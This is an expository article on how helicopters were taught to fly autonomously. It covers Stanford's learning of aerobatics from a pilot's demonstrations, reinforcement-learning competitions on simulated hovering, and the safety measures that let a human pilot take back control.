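*Dynamic time warping* finds the best match between two sequences that run at different speeds. Engineers developed it for speech recognition, where people say the same word at different rates, and biologists use a close relative to align genetic sequences. A recording of 200 steps, with three choices at each, has about $10^{95}$ possible matches. The computer avoids trying them all by building the best match one step at a time. Let $Q(s,t)$ be the best score for the recording up to step $s$ if that step matches time $t$ on the path. Then

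$$Q(s,t) = \ell(y_s \mid z_t) + \max_{t'}\big[\ell(t \mid t') + Q(s-1,t')\big]$$

where $t'$ can be one, two or three steps before $t$. The first term scores how well the recorded state fits the path there, and $\ell(t \mid t')$ scores the size of the jump. Each value of $Q$ requires only three comparisons, because the best way to reach any earlier match is already known.

If the computer chose the path and the noise levels together, it could get an infinitely high score by following the crude model exactly and setting the noise in the dynamics to zero, and the recordings would hardly matter. Coates and colleagues therefore averaged over all possible paths while estimating the noise, and chose a single path only at the end.

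The time-warping step also treats the current estimate of the path as certain. This makes the calculation manageable, but means the step only approximately improves the overall score. The team had no guarantee that the procedure would find the best answer and relied on it working well in practice.

For the first airshow, the computer inferred loops that were rounder and more alike than the ones Oku had flown, even though nobody had programmed it to make loops round. Oku's recorded loops were uneven in different places, so the unevenness largely disappeared when the computer combined them.

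### A model for each moment

Matching the recordings in time also improved the dynamics model. The 12-number state leaves out the airflow, so the same state can lead to different results depending on what the helicopter has just done. But at a given point in a given manoeuvre, the helicopter has just done roughly the same things each time, so the airflow is roughly the same too.

The team therefore fitted a separate model for each moment of the manoeuvre. For the model at time $t$, data from time $t'$ had the weight

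$$W(t') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma$ usually between one and two seconds. If $\sigma$ is one second, data from a second away get 37% of full weight, and data from two seconds away get about 2%. Weighting data by similarity of state, as the R-50's simulator did in 2003, would have required a new fit during flight for every prediction, and the controller asked for about 52,000 predictions a second. Weights that depend only on time let the computer prepare all the models before take-off.

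Each model is reliable only near its own part of the manoeuvre, so the helicopter has to stay close to the target. To help keep it there, the computer recalculated the controller 20 times a second, starting from the helicopter's actual state and looking two seconds ahead. In simulation, two seconds was usually enough to bring the helicopter about 80% of the way back to its path. Looking five seconds ahead would have been ideal, but the computer was too slow.

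The controllers followed their targets almost perfectly in the simulator, as expected, because the computer had derived the model and the target from the same flights and made them consistent with each other. Only a real flight could reveal errors common to both.

### Tic-tocs, rolls and airshows

In a tic-toc, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings rapidly back and forth in place, like an upside-down pendulum. The team tried repeatedly to fly it with hand-written targets but failed, because pitch angle, thrust, and horizontal and vertical motion affect one another and the engineers could not find a combination that a helicopter could fly. The first target that the algorithm inferred from Oku's attempts worked on its first flight.

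This is the clearest evidence for the method, since the hand-written approach failed completely at the same task. During rolls, the helicopter's position in the plane perpendicular to the roll axis had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with about 4.6 metres with the 2006 method. The helicopter also used less collective, a rough measure of energy use. But the team had changed both the target and the dynamics model, so these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

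In the first airshow, Stanford's helicopter flew a stall-turn, loops, a hurricane, flips, rolls, a tic-toc and several other manoeuvres without a pause. For comparison, the team included the MIT helicopter's three manoeuvres in the first ten seconds. Eric Feron, who had worked on the MIT helicopter, said in the university press release *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008) that Stanford's range of manoeuvres was "by far the largest" in the field.

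On its first autonomous airshow, the helicopter had a root-mean-square position error of 3.29 metres. The team then used the 2005 loop of test flights and refitting, which reduced the error to 1.75 metres. This procedure suits computer control because a computer flies a manoeuvre almost the same way every time, so each flight adds data where the next one will need it.

The theorem behind that loop assumes a correct model. Abbeel and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that this assumption was very unlikely to hold for their helicopter, so the theorem does not explain the improvement.

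The researchers did not change the target trajectory between flights. Updating the model and controller took seconds, but inferring the target again would have taken several minutes, and a tank of fuel lasted only about eight minutes. As a result, the target could be not quite flyable under the updated model, but the mismatch was usually small and the controller could handle it.

Abbeel and colleagues used the same crude model for every manoeuvre. They reported that once they had this model, they could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

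### Why the exact weights mattered less

In 2006 the reward weights had to be chosen carefully, but Abbeel and colleagues found that "a fairly wide range of reward functions" worked well with inferred targets. They thought this was probably because the targets were very close to something the helicopter could fly.

In the earlier example of a flip with 3 units of unavoidable error, doubling the weight on height moved half a unit of error from height to angle. If the target is nearly flyable and forces only 0.3 units of error, the same doubling moves only 0.05 units. The weights still affect how the helicopter recovers from a gust, but they no longer determine the basic shape of the manoeuvre.

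The new reward function had 21 features and penalised departures from the target states, from the commands on the inferred path, and from the changes in those commands. According to *Apprenticeship Learning For Helicopter Control*, it was often enough to scale the features to about the same size, much as Ng and colleagues had done for hovering in 2003.

The finding is informal, because the team did not publish which reward functions it tried or how well the helicopter flew with each one. It still fits the theory and suggests that much of the trouble in 2006 came from the targets.

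Inferring the manoeuvre from demonstrations also meant that Oku specified most of the goal by flying it, and the weights became a minor choice. The engineers still decided which attempts were good enough to use, and they and Oku decided what advice to add.

Whether this counts as learning a reward function depends on the definition. The algorithm does not infer the weights, which were the unknown part in the 2004 theorem. But *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, the 2009 commentary, includes the target trajectory in the reward function. By that definition, the computer learned the most important part of the reward function from demonstrations.

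### Landing without an engine

Autorotation shows that the flight a pilot intends may not be the best one for a machine to copy. When a helicopter's engine fails, air flowing up through the rotor during the descent can keep the rotor turning. The pilot uses the energy stored in the spinning rotor to slow the fall just before touchdown. *Autonomous Autorotation of an RC Helicopter* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2008) reported the first controller to take a radio-controlled helicopter through the whole descent and landing.

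Raising the collective increases lift but slows the rotor, and the FAA warns pilots that rotor speed may fall rapidly if they keep the collective raised too long. If the rotor turns too slowly, the controls stop working properly and the helicopter hits the ground.

The team added rotor speed to the helicopter's state and divided the manoeuvre into three phases:

| Phase | Begins | Target |
|---|---|---|
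| Glide | When the engine disengages | 8 m/s forwards, 5 m/s downwards, rotor at 1,150 rpm |
| Flare | 9 m above the ground | A slowed version of the pilot's best flare |
| Landing | 0.5 m above the ground | Level and motionless while the rotor slows |

In powered flight the rotor turns at about 1,700 rpm. Since the stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, the rotor enters the flare with a little under half its usual energy. In the steady glide, a 5.5-kilogram helicopter sinking at 5 metres per second loses potential energy at a rate of about 270 watts, which must supply all the power that air resistance takes from the rotor and the body.

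Collecting data for the model was awkward because large stick movements during an autorotation use up the rotor's energy. Abbeel and colleagues therefore modelled the effect of each control as proportional to rotor speed. They could then learn these effects from ordinary powered flight, where large movements are safe, and apply the result at lower rotor speeds.

One demonstration, rather than five, was enough to set the target for the flare, because a flare lasts only a few seconds and a skilled pilot flies it in much the same way each time. The team took Oku's best flare and slowed it down so that the helicopter would have no forward speed at the end.

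The researchers slowed the approach because the computer measured height above the ground less accurately than Oku could judge it, but measured rotor speed more accurately. Oku's sense of height let him come in fast and pitch back at just the right moment, which turns forward speed into rotor speed. The computer could hold the rotor speed accurately all the way down, so it needed less forward speed in reserve, and a slower approach was safer for it.

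Coming in fast was not an error on Oku's part, so removing the errors from his flights would not have produced the slower flare. He and the machine both aimed for a gentle landing, but the safest way to achieve it was different for each. The engineers knew this because they understood the sensors, and they changed the target by hand.

The helicopter made 25 autorotation landings, all gentle and without damage. If the true chance of a damaging landing were 11%, a run of 25 good ones would still happen about one time in 20, so the tests cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate. Each test also began in the same way, from a hover followed by two seconds of forward flight. (The engine was idling and disconnected from the rotor, not switched off.)

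The example also complicates a common test for faults in a learning system. *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft textbook by Ng, describes the test, which compares the computer's output with a better one from a person. If the scoring function gives the person's version a higher score, the search failed to find a good answer. Otherwise, the scoring function is wrong. Ng's next example is the autorotation landing. The test could mislead if applied to Oku's flare, because a reward function that scores the fast flare below a slower one may be right for the machine.

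### Chaos without a demonstration of chaos

In the manoeuvre called chaos, the helicopter flips over and over in place while spinning about the axis of its main rotor, typically at more than 300 degrees per second. Many pilots consider it the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre. The Stanford helicopter flew it using only demonstrations of ordinary in-place flips.

The fast spin was too unpredictable for the usual controller. Abbeel and colleagues solved this by removing the spin from the dynamics model and the target. They could do so because a spinning rotor forms a disc that looks the same whichever way the helicopter's nose points. The computer controlled only the disc's tilt and position, and the disc followed the path it takes in a normal flip.

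The cyclic controls still act relative to the helicopter's body, so the computer had to convert each planned movement of the disc into the right command for the direction the nose was pointing. It held each command for a twentieth of a second. At 320 degrees per second, the body turns 16 degrees in that time, so a command that was correct at the start would be 16 degrees off by the end. The team corrected for half of the turn, 8 degrees, so that the command pointed the right way on average.

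With the spin rate set to zero, this controller flew a normal flip, though the tail slowly drifted. The engineers set the rate to 320 degrees per second to fly the chaos manoeuvre.

The engineers built chaos without a recording of it, using the motion of the disc from Oku's flips and their own knowledge that chaos is a flip with a fast spin added. The computer therefore did not infer what a pilot intended by the manoeuvre. The method worked because the flip and the spin can be separated almost completely. The team found no such simple decomposition for a tic-toc when it tried to write the target by hand.

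A proper chaos should also look irregular, with the helicopter's orientation changing smoothly without repeating. Human pilots often fall into a rhythm that links the flips to the spin. For example, at 320 degrees per second, one turn takes 1.125 seconds, so a flip that took exactly 2.25 seconds would bring the helicopter back to the same orientation every two turns. Abbeel and colleagues published plots of a sustained chaos but did not report a measure of how irregular it was or compare it with a pilot's chaos.

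They also suggested, as an extension, a broader way to fly without a demonstration of the whole task. The computer would learn a library of short manoeuvres, and a planning program would join them for each mission. They did not report test flights of this method.

### Better than the pilot

The papers differ in how strongly they claim that the helicopter outflew the pilot who taught it. The workshop paper reported that the helicopter's performance met or exceeded the pilot's. The 2008 paper claimed that it exceeded the pilot's demonstrations in every case, and the 2010 paper claimed that it flew as well as the pilot and often better.

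The algorithm's standard for good flying was what the expert pilot was trying to do. An expert can fall short of that, so a machine could outperform the expert. The press release instead says the researchers defined "flying well" as whatever an expert pilot does at an airshow, and by that definition no machine could fly better than the expert.

By this standard, the helicopter had two advantages. Its target contained fewer errors than any single attempt by Oku, and it followed that target more consistently than Oku repeated his own manoeuvres. In *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation* (September 2008), Oremus described a demonstration in which Oku flew a routine and then let go of the controls. The helicopter steadied itself in a hover and, after a moment, began its own version of the routine.

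However, distance from the inferred target is a somewhat unfair way to compare the computer with Oku, because the computer was given the target and built to follow it, while Oku never saw it. The team plotted both sets of flights but gave no figure for the pilot to compare with the helicopter's 1.75 metres. Consistency is a fairer measure because it does not depend on the target being right, but a helicopter can also repeat the same error on every flight.

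The best evidence that the target was right is that Oku agreed the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations. He was well placed to judge because he knew what he had been trying to do. But he was not independent, since he had built the helicopters and worked with the team. The researchers did not report scores from contest judges or from pilots who did not know which flights were autonomous.

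The comparison also covers only the manoeuvres Oku had demonstrated, on aircraft the team had instrumented and modelled. Coates said in the press release that Oku could pick up a helicopter he had never seen and fly "amazing aerobatics" with it. The computer needed about 20 minutes of flight data before it could begin to learn a manoeuvre, and then about ten demonstrations from Oku.

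## Simulated hovering in the reinforcement learning competitions

From 2008, the Reinforcement Learning Competition let researchers without a helicopter work on the hovering problem. Entrants received a simulator that Stanford had built from XCell Tempest flight data, but no demonstrations from a pilot like Oku. The organisers fixed the reward function, and each entry had to learn by flying in an unfamiliar wind.

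*Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition* (Whiteson, Tanner and White, 2010) describes six problems and a redesigned evaluation meant to encourage robust learning methods. The competition ended with a workshop in Helsinki in July 2008. Andrew Ng led a discussion there on the challenges of testing reinforcement learning by experiment, according to ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition Workshop 2008 Program* (2008). Helicopter hovering returned in 2009, 2013 and 2014.

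### The rules

The simulated helicopter had the usual 12 state variables, and the controller set the usual four controls ten times a second. A flight lasted ten minutes, or 6,000 decisions, and began at the hover point, where every variable is zero. The reward at each decision was

$$r(s) = -\sum_i s_i^2$$

This formula has no weights, so one metre of position error counts as much as one metre per second of speed. Lean adds very little to the penalty because the simulator recorded orientation as the sine of half the angle, so a lean of 10 degrees counts the same as being 9 centimetres off the hover point. The formula also does not include the commands, so entrants, unlike the Stanford team, faced no penalty for jerky control.

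A flight ended in a crash if the helicopter went beyond any of four limits:

- 20 metres from the hover point along any axis
- 5 metres per second along any axis
- two full turns per second about any axis
- 30 degrees from the target orientation

After a crash, the controller received the worst possible reward for all the remaining time. That reward, calculated with every variable at its limit, was a loss of about 1,750 points per decision, so a crash at the start of a flight lost roughly 10 million points. A good controller in the 2009 event lost about 216 points in a whole flight. One early crash lost as many points as more than 40,000 good flights, twice the number of flights in the entire event.

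The 2008 competition had 15 test runs of 1,000 flights each. The wind stayed constant throughout each run, at up to 5 metres per second along each horizontal axis. The organisers released ten sample versions of the task in advance but did not reveal how they differed.

They also supplied a controller that was safe but imprecise. Hayat, in *Helicopter Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a student project on the 2014 version, gives its formulas. The one for the collective control is

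$$u_{\text{collective}} = 0.23 + 0.0513\,z + 0.1348\,\dot z$$

where $z$ is how far the helicopter has sunk below its target and $\dot z$ is how fast it is sinking. The constant 0.23 supports the helicopter's weight, and the other terms add thrust when it sinks. All four formulas are linear and none keeps a running total of past errors, which is probably one reason why the helicopter hovers imprecisely in a steady wind.

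### Ten controllers prepared in advance

Rogier Koppejan and Shimon Whiteson, a co-author of the official report, won the 2008 helicopter event with *neuroevolution*. Their controller was a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights. The computer kept a population of these networks, scored each on one simulated flight, made altered copies of the better ones and discarded the worse.

Evolving a good controller this way took tens of thousands of flights. At ten minutes each, 20,000 flights would take a real helicopter 139 days of continuous flying. It was also far more than the 1,000 flights of a test run, and many of the early networks would have crashed. Koppejan and Whiteson therefore did the evolution beforehand:

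1. Before the event, they evolved one controller for each of the ten sample winds.
2. In each test run, they used the first ten flights to try each controller once.
3. They flew the remaining 990 flights with whichever had scored best.

The plan depended on controllers that could fly without crashing in a wind they had not evolved for. Koppejan and Whiteson compared networks that had a single layer of weights with networks whose layout human experts had designed for helicopters. The single-layer networks often crashed in other sample winds. None of the networks with the expert layout crashed, although their penalties were about ten times higher than in the wind they had evolved for. Two methods that evolved the layout as well as the weights did not find a better layout than the experts' design. Evolution was faster when it started from a copy of the supplied controller instead of from scratch.

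Six entries completed the event. Only the winning entry and one other avoided crashing, and all the others received at least a hundred times the winner's penalty. The organisers wanted to reward learning during the test, but the winning entry did nearly all its learning beforehand and used the test only to choose one of ten controllers.

An entry from the Complutense University of Madrid did learn during the test. Martín H. and de Lope (2009), in *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, also evolved neural networks, but they used the scored flights as trials. They started from safe controllers and allowed only tiny changes from one generation to the next. The entry kept pace with the winners for about a third of the event, then crashed three times and finished fourth.

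A later method, genetic programming, evolved mathematical expressions instead of weights. The computer makes new candidates by altering expressions or swapping parts between them. Dracopoulos and Effraimidis (2012), in *Genetic programming for generalised helicopter hovering control*, reported results similar to the 2008 winner's and in some cases better, even in unfamiliar wind. This search also had the supplied controller in its initial population, as Effraimidis (2016) shows in *Computation Approaches for Continuous Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The comparison took place years after the competition, when everyone could study the simulator, so it is better evidence of the quality of the final controllers than of how genetic programming would have fared as an entry.

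### Learning a model from the first flight

Koppejan and Whiteson had wanted to learn a dynamics model during the test and evolve controllers inside it, where a crash costs nothing. They could not get an accurate enough model in time for the competition. Afterwards they succeeded by using equations that Abbeel and colleagues had published for a hovering helicopter. The equation for forward speed $u$, for example, is

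$$u_{t+1} - u_t = C_u u_t + g_u + D_u + \text{noise}$$

where $g_u$ is the effect of gravity along the helicopter's forward axis, and the computer estimates the constants $C_u$ and $D_u$ from flight data. The equation has no term for wind, but a steady wind pushes a hovering helicopter in the same way all the time, so $D_u$ can absorb it.

The computer flew the simulated helicopter once with a safe controller, fitted the model to data from that flight, and evolved a new controller in the model. Some models fitted to a single flight were poor, and this method did worse than the winning entry's. A second version refitted the model after every flight until the helicopter performed as well as the model predicted, and it did better than the winning method across 100 test winds. This second version resembles the 2005 loop of test flights and refitting, with a safe controller in place of the pilot.

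Linear regression produced more useful models than evolution did, with a single pass through the data, while evolution needed about 2,000 evaluations.

### Changing wind in 2009

For 2009 the organisers made the wind vary during a flight:

$$w(t) = A\sin(\omega t + \varphi) + c$$

The swing $A$ and the average $c$ could each reach 5 metres per second. At the highest frequency, the wind completed ten full cycles a second, one for each decision the controller made.

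Both of Koppejan and Whiteson's methods performed worse. The constant $D_u$ could no longer represent the wind, and controllers evolved with the faulty model lost about 448 points a flight. The controllers evolved in advance lost only 216 when they didn't crash, but trying them in unfamiliar winds caused a crash in about one run in ten. Koppejan and Whiteson guessed at other forms for the model, such as one with a steady vertical wind, but none worked better. They concluded that learning a reliable helicopter model is feasible only with considerable expert knowledge of the form it should take. The Stanford team had that knowledge and had also spent years flying the aircraft.

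Their 2009 entry combined the two methods. It first tried the two safest specialised controllers and fitted a model to those flights. It then evolved three more controllers in the model, tried each once and kept the best of the five. As a safeguard, a "generic" controller evolved in still air took over if any position, velocity or rate of rotation went outside the range from −0.5 to 0.5.

This entry led through 19 of the 20 test runs, and the improved Madrid entry incurred 85% more penalty over those runs. In the third flight of the last run, one of the controllers evolved in the model flew the helicopter out of the safe range. The safeguard switched to the generic controller as intended, but that controller could not recover. The helicopter crashed, and the Madrid team won.

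Koppejan and Whiteson later found that the safeguard had detected danger early enough. The problem was the generic controller, which had evolved to hover precisely and had avoided crashing in the sample winds only by chance. The organisers' imprecise controller was a better fallback.

| Method | Winds | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among controllers evolved in advance | Sample | About 10% |
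| Choosing among controllers evolved in advance | Competition | 2.7% |
| Combined method, generic controller as fallback | Competition | 1% |
| Combined method, supplied controller as fallback | 100 test winds | None in 300 |

An entry with a 1% chance of crashing in each run has an 18% chance of crashing at least once in 20 runs. The 2009 entry was therefore somewhat unlucky, but its average score in the later tests was also worse than the Madrid entry's score in the event. Koppejan and Whiteson could not retest the winning Madrid entry, because its network weights came from an improvised training process that the Madrid team could not describe in enough detail to reproduce.

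Such a large penalty also affects which controller to enter, because the one with the best average score isn't necessarily the most likely to win. Koppejan and Whiteson suggested that entrants should accept a worse average in return for less variation. How much caution is best depends on the number of test runs set by the competition.

### A different helicopter each time

In both competitions, some controllers were safe in nearly any wind, which made exploration much easier. Koppejan and Whiteson devised a harder version without wind. They instead drew 12 parameters of the helicopter's dynamics at random, typically within 30% of their normal values, so that no single controller could fly every helicopter safely.

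Like Bagnell and Schneider in 2001, they searched for a controller that did well across many possible helicopters, then used it to gather data on the one at hand. Each candidate's score now depended heavily on which helicopter it happened to fly, so one flight was not enough to judge it. Flying each candidate five times gave good results but took a great deal of computation.

Koppejan and Whiteson saved effort by giving more flights to candidates whose ranking was still in doubt. The standard way to decide which rankings are in doubt uses Hoeffding's inequality, the worst-case bound behind the huge numbers of demonstrations in the 2004 theorem. It was just as impractical here. When scores can range over 10 million points, ten flights fix a controller's average only to within about 4.3 million either way, at 95% confidence. They instead assumed that scores follow a bell curve, which isn't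 strictly true but gave much narrower ranges and better controllers for the same number of simulated flights.

### Staying close to a safe controller

Random exploration does not work on this task. When Hayat sent random commands to the simulator, the helicopter crashed within 0.2 to 0.7 seconds. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) looked for a way to explore while staying within the states that a safe but weak baseline controller could handle.

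They first copied the baseline. Initially, they stored all 600,000 decisions from 100 flights and had the copy repeat the command from the most similar stored state, but it crashed constantly, an example of the compounding error that affects behavioural cloning. They succeeded by collecting cases while the copy flew. Whenever it reached a state too far from any in its memory, the baseline took over and the computer stored the baseline's command. The copy thus learned from the states it reached itself, as in DAgger, and needed fewer than 50,000 stored cases.

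The computer then added small random changes to the stored commands and kept the changes from flights that scored close to the best so far. In unfamiliar states, the baseline again took control until the helicopter returned to a known one. The size of the random changes, $\sigma$, set the amount of risk. García and Fernández ran each method ten times, for 5,000 flights each.

| Method | Average penalty per flight | Crashes |
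|---|---|---|
| Copy of the baseline, before improvement | 85,130 | None |
| Exploration with $\sigma = 0.0009$ | 36,020 | None |
| Exploration with $\sigma = 0.009$ | 15,140 | Few |
| Madrid team's evolutionary method | 14,260 | Many more |

Exploration without crashes more than halved the penalty, but most of the remaining improvement came with some crashes. Further increases in $\sigma$ caused more crashes without improving the flying. Crashes occurred early in learning with the evolutionary method and later with the safer one.

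The evolutionary method's slight lead depends on the penalty for a crash. In the same study, a controller that crashed on nearly every flight lost an average of only 108,548 points, so the crash penalty must have been far smaller than the competition's. With a penalty in the millions, the safer method would probably have scored better.

### What free crashes can and cannot show

A simulator allows experiments that nobody would attempt with a real helicopter. *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) compares two methods that explored partly at random and reports that both took around 70,000 flights before their performance stabilized. Researchers can also repeat a test hundreds of times in the same winds to find out whether one method really beats another. The Stanford flight tests, with one aircraft and a pilot standing by, could not provide such comparisons.

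Even in a simulator, though, many controllers crash early and so reveal almost nothing, as Martinez-Cantin (2024) points out in *Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Kernels for Robot Control*. If nearly every setting of the weights earns the same terrible score, the scores don't show which way to adjust the weights. Martinez-Cantin therefore used a method that searches more finely around the few settings that work.

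Hayat changed the reward instead, replacing $r$ with $e^{r/r_0}$, where $r_0$ is a positive constant. The new reward is 1 for a perfect hover and close to 0 for any large error, so it levels off much like Bagnell and Schneider's saturating cost. The network, which had started as a copy of the supplied controller, learned better with this reward. Hayat could use it for training, but the competition still scored flights with its own formula.

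The crash counts are weaker evidence about safety. A "crash" in this task means exceeding one of four limits, and the real XCell Tempest had leaned about 30 degrees throughout its funnels without harm. The simulator models flight near a hover, so it cannot show whether a helicopter beyond those limits would recover. It also leaves out mechanical failure, and in 2008 and 2009 it gave the controller exact measurements of the state.

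A crash-free record also holds only for the conditions tested. García and Fernández showed this in a simulated parking task. When they tripled the random disturbance to the car's controls, a controller that had never hit the wall hit it repeatedly, even with exploration switched off. The 300 crash-free runs in the helicopter task are limited in the same way, since all of them used winds from the organisers' formula.

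### Hovering benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent hovering benchmarks simulate quadrotors, small drones with four rotors, instead of the XCell Tempest. In *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone has to hover for ten seconds at a height of one metre. At each step it loses a point for every metre of height error, with smaller penalties for drift, speed and tilt. The penalty for a crash is a fixed 100 points, so a controller that would lose more than that in the rest of the flight scores better by crashing at once. The 2008 rule prevented this by giving a crashed helicopter the worst possible score for the remaining time.

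Wind is still difficult for learned controllers. *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training in a simulator with changing wind, where controllers often stop improving or get worse after long training. In ten test flights in a wind of 3 metres per second, the drone reached its hover point 90% of the time. *AirGym* (2025) uses hovering as the most basic of five tasks and also tests learned controllers on real drones, which the helicopter competitions never did.

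## What kept the helicopters from crashing

The Yamaha R-50 that the Berkeley and Stanford team flew in 2003 cost about 70,000 dollars, and its blade tips moved at an appreciable fraction of the speed of sound, so a crash would have been expensive and dangerous. The theorems of 2004 and 2005 put no limit on how badly a test flight could go, so the teams checked their simulators before take-off and restricted what pilots did while gathering data. A human could also take back the controls during the flight.

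### Checking the simulator

Ng and colleagues wanted to be reasonably confident that a controller that flew safely in the simulator would also fly safely in the air. They worried that the simulator might make flying look too steady, because the random noise it added at each step was independent of the noise at the step before. Real disturbances tend to persist, so the errors they cause add up faster.

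Suppose the noise changes the helicopter's speed by about 1 centimetre per second at each step. At 50 steps a second, two seconds of independent noise add up to a typical error of 10 centimetres per second, because most of the changes cancel. If each change has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the typical error is about 41 centimetres per second. A controller that had practised only with independent noise would meet disturbances about four times as large on its first flight.

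The team looked for this fault in 140 seconds of flight data that it had not used to build the model. It started the model from the helicopter's true state, fed it the commands the pilot had given, and plotted the prediction with error bars of two standard deviations. Every two seconds it reset the prediction to the true state. If the model is right, the real helicopter should be outside the bars about 5% of the time. With the correlated noise in the example, it would be outside them more than 60% of the time after two seconds.

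Ng and colleagues examined many such plots, over various lengths of time, and checked that the real state "rarely" left the error bars, though they did not publish a percentage. To choose how widely the model should average over past data, they tested its predictions at individual moments of flight. For each test they left out 16 seconds of flight around that moment, because neighbouring moments are almost identical and the model could otherwise predict well just by copying one.

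These checks covered only the kind of flying the pilot had done. A learned controller might fly differently, and the large crash penalties in the reward functions of 2001 and 2003 discouraged that. Bagnell and Schneider also protected against this by scoring each controller on many plausible models, and they cited earlier work in which this approach had produced safer controllers.

For the inverted hover of 2004, the Stanford team also had pilots fly the simulator and judge how realistic it was. Pilots can try commands that aren't in any recording and notice at once if the response feels wrong. But they also adapt to an unfamiliar aircraft within minutes, so they may compensate for a small error in the simulator without noticing it.

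By 2008 the simulator had become a weaker test for aerobatics, because its model and the target trajectory came from the same demonstrations.

### Limits on gathering data

The quickest way to improve a model is to collect data where it is least accurate, which on a helicopter is often where flying is most dangerous. Abbeel and colleagues wrote in 2006 that exploration policies "would invariably lead to crashes". They instead alternated test flights with refitting the model, and had never needed more than three rounds. They also declined to test in flight any reward weights they considered unsafe.

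In 2006 the team recorded only upright flight because of its sensors, not for safety. The team said it restricted the autorotation data for safety, since large stick movements slow an unpowered rotor. The pilot recorded ten minutes of autorotations with small, gentle stick movements and another ten minutes of powered flight with full ones. The team could combine the two recordings because its model scaled each control's effect with rotor speed.

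A helicopter's lift changes within about two rotor spans of the ground, roughly three metres for the Stanford helicopters, because the ground alters the airflow. Large commands are unsafe at that height, and Abbeel and colleagues found the effect hard to model. They settled for a fixed correction to the predicted height, estimated from flight data. The model was therefore crudest in the last three metres of a landing, where the helicopter had the least room for error.

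In the notes on its published flight data, the team also warned that a computer should not send commands outside the range of the controls, which were scaled to run from about −1 to 1. Without that limit, a program could send values that a pilot could not, because a pilot's stick physically stops at the end of its travel.

### Who had the controls

In the inverted flights of 2004, a circuit called a takeover board let the pilot and the computer exchange control. The pilot took off, turned the helicopter upside down and then handed control to the computer. The learned controller therefore never had to perform the half roll, and it started from a state close to the one it had been trained in.

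The later aerobatic helicopters used an ordinary hobby transmitter, the handheld unit a pilot uses to fly a model. Such transmitters have a "buddy port", which normally connects a student's controls to an instructor's transmitter. The Stanford team plugged the computer into this port in place of the student's controls. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the safety pilot held down a switch. When the pilot let go, the transmitter went back to sending the pilot's own stick positions.

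This arrangement made human control the default. If the program froze or sent nonsense, the safety pilot could take over by releasing the switch, and the pilot's commands did not pass through the computer. But the pilot could not override a fault in the transmitter, radio link, receiver or servos (the small motors that move the blades' control rods), because the pilot's commands and the program's both went through them.

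The computer also had to detect whether it or the pilot was flying. A second receiver on the ground picked up the commands sent to the helicopter, and the computer marked its own by lengthening one pulse by 0.05 milliseconds. The receiver could detect this change, but it was too small to affect the helicopter. Without the mark, a controller that keeps running totals of past errors could continue adding to them while the pilot flew, then resume control using totals that no longer made sense.

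### When the optimiser did not finish

From 2007 the controller also had a fallback. It had time for only three repetitions of the LQR calculation in each twentieth of a second. If the calculation had not converged by then, the computer used a controller that it had calculated before the flight. At the next step, it restarted the optimisation with a fictional helicopter that was easy to control, and moved to the model of the real one in three stages.

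The precomputed controller was least accurate when the helicopter was far off course, which is probably also when the optimisation was most likely to fail. Abbeel and colleagues did not report how often the computer fell back on this controller, but they tested it alone by flying the second airshow repeatedly without recalculation, in winds below 5 miles per hour. The helicopter completed every show, though it scored much worse on the measure the controllers were designed to minimise.

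In winds of around 20 miles per hour, the team saw the recalculating controller finish manoeuvres that would have been impossible with the precomputed controllers. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees inward to get back to its position. The fallback could probably cover a missed calculation lasting a twentieth of a second, but if the gap had been longer on a windy day, the safety pilot would have had to take over.

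### What LQR guarantees

According to the 2010 paper, the controllers' formal guarantees of robustness are the general safety margins they inherit from LQR. An analysis specific to helicopters was beyond the paper's scope.

The one-dimensional hover, with drift rate $a$ and gain $K$, illustrates these margins. If the real controls have only a fraction $g$ of their predicted strength, the drift changes at the rate $a - gK$, and the helicopter stays stable as long as $g > a/K$. LQR's gain for an unstable aircraft is always more than $2a$, so the controls can lose half their strength and the hover will remain stable.

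LQR also tolerates some delay between measuring the drift and correcting it. With $a = 1$ per second, the margins for the three controllers compared earlier are as follows.

| Gain $K$ | Weakest controls it can tolerate | Longest delay it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 11.0 | 9% of predicted strength | 0.13 s |
| 2.4 | 41% | 0.52 s |
| 2.0 | 50% | 0.60 s |

The most aggressive controller copes best with weak controls and worst with delay. No choice of weights gives the most protection against both.

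The guarantee assumes linear dynamics and exact knowledge of the state. Neither assumption holds for a helicopter in a flip, since its dynamics change as it turns over and the computer has to estimate its state from noisy sensors. Abbeel and colleagues also pointed out that the analysis does not cover changes in the helicopter's mass, engine or servos, or in the density of the air.

Based on many successful flights and extensive simulation, they judged the system nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most of the manoeuvres. They added that such experience is "the only 'guarantee' we have" for human pilots too.

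The comparison with pilots is fair up to a point, because there is no mathematical proof that they will fly safely either. But a longer record of successful flights is stronger evidence, and the paper does not include the number of flights. It takes about 300 flights without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of flights fail. At five minutes per airshow, that is 25 hours of flying. The team may well have flown that much, but readers cannot estimate the failure rate without the number of attempts and failures.

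### A monitor that rejects bad controllers

In 2004, Ng and Kim wrote in *Stable adaptive control with online learning* that replacing a formal guarantee with tests alone is usually infeasible. To show convincingly that a fleet of 100 aircraft can fly safely for 10,000 hours each, a company would need a million hours of test flights. They had also found that people in industry often worried about the stability of controllers that keep learning in flight.

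Such controllers are hard to analyse because two safe controllers can be unsafe in combination. Ng and Kim gave an example in which the state is a pair of numbers, and each controller multiplies it by one of these tables at every step:

$$D_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 10 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

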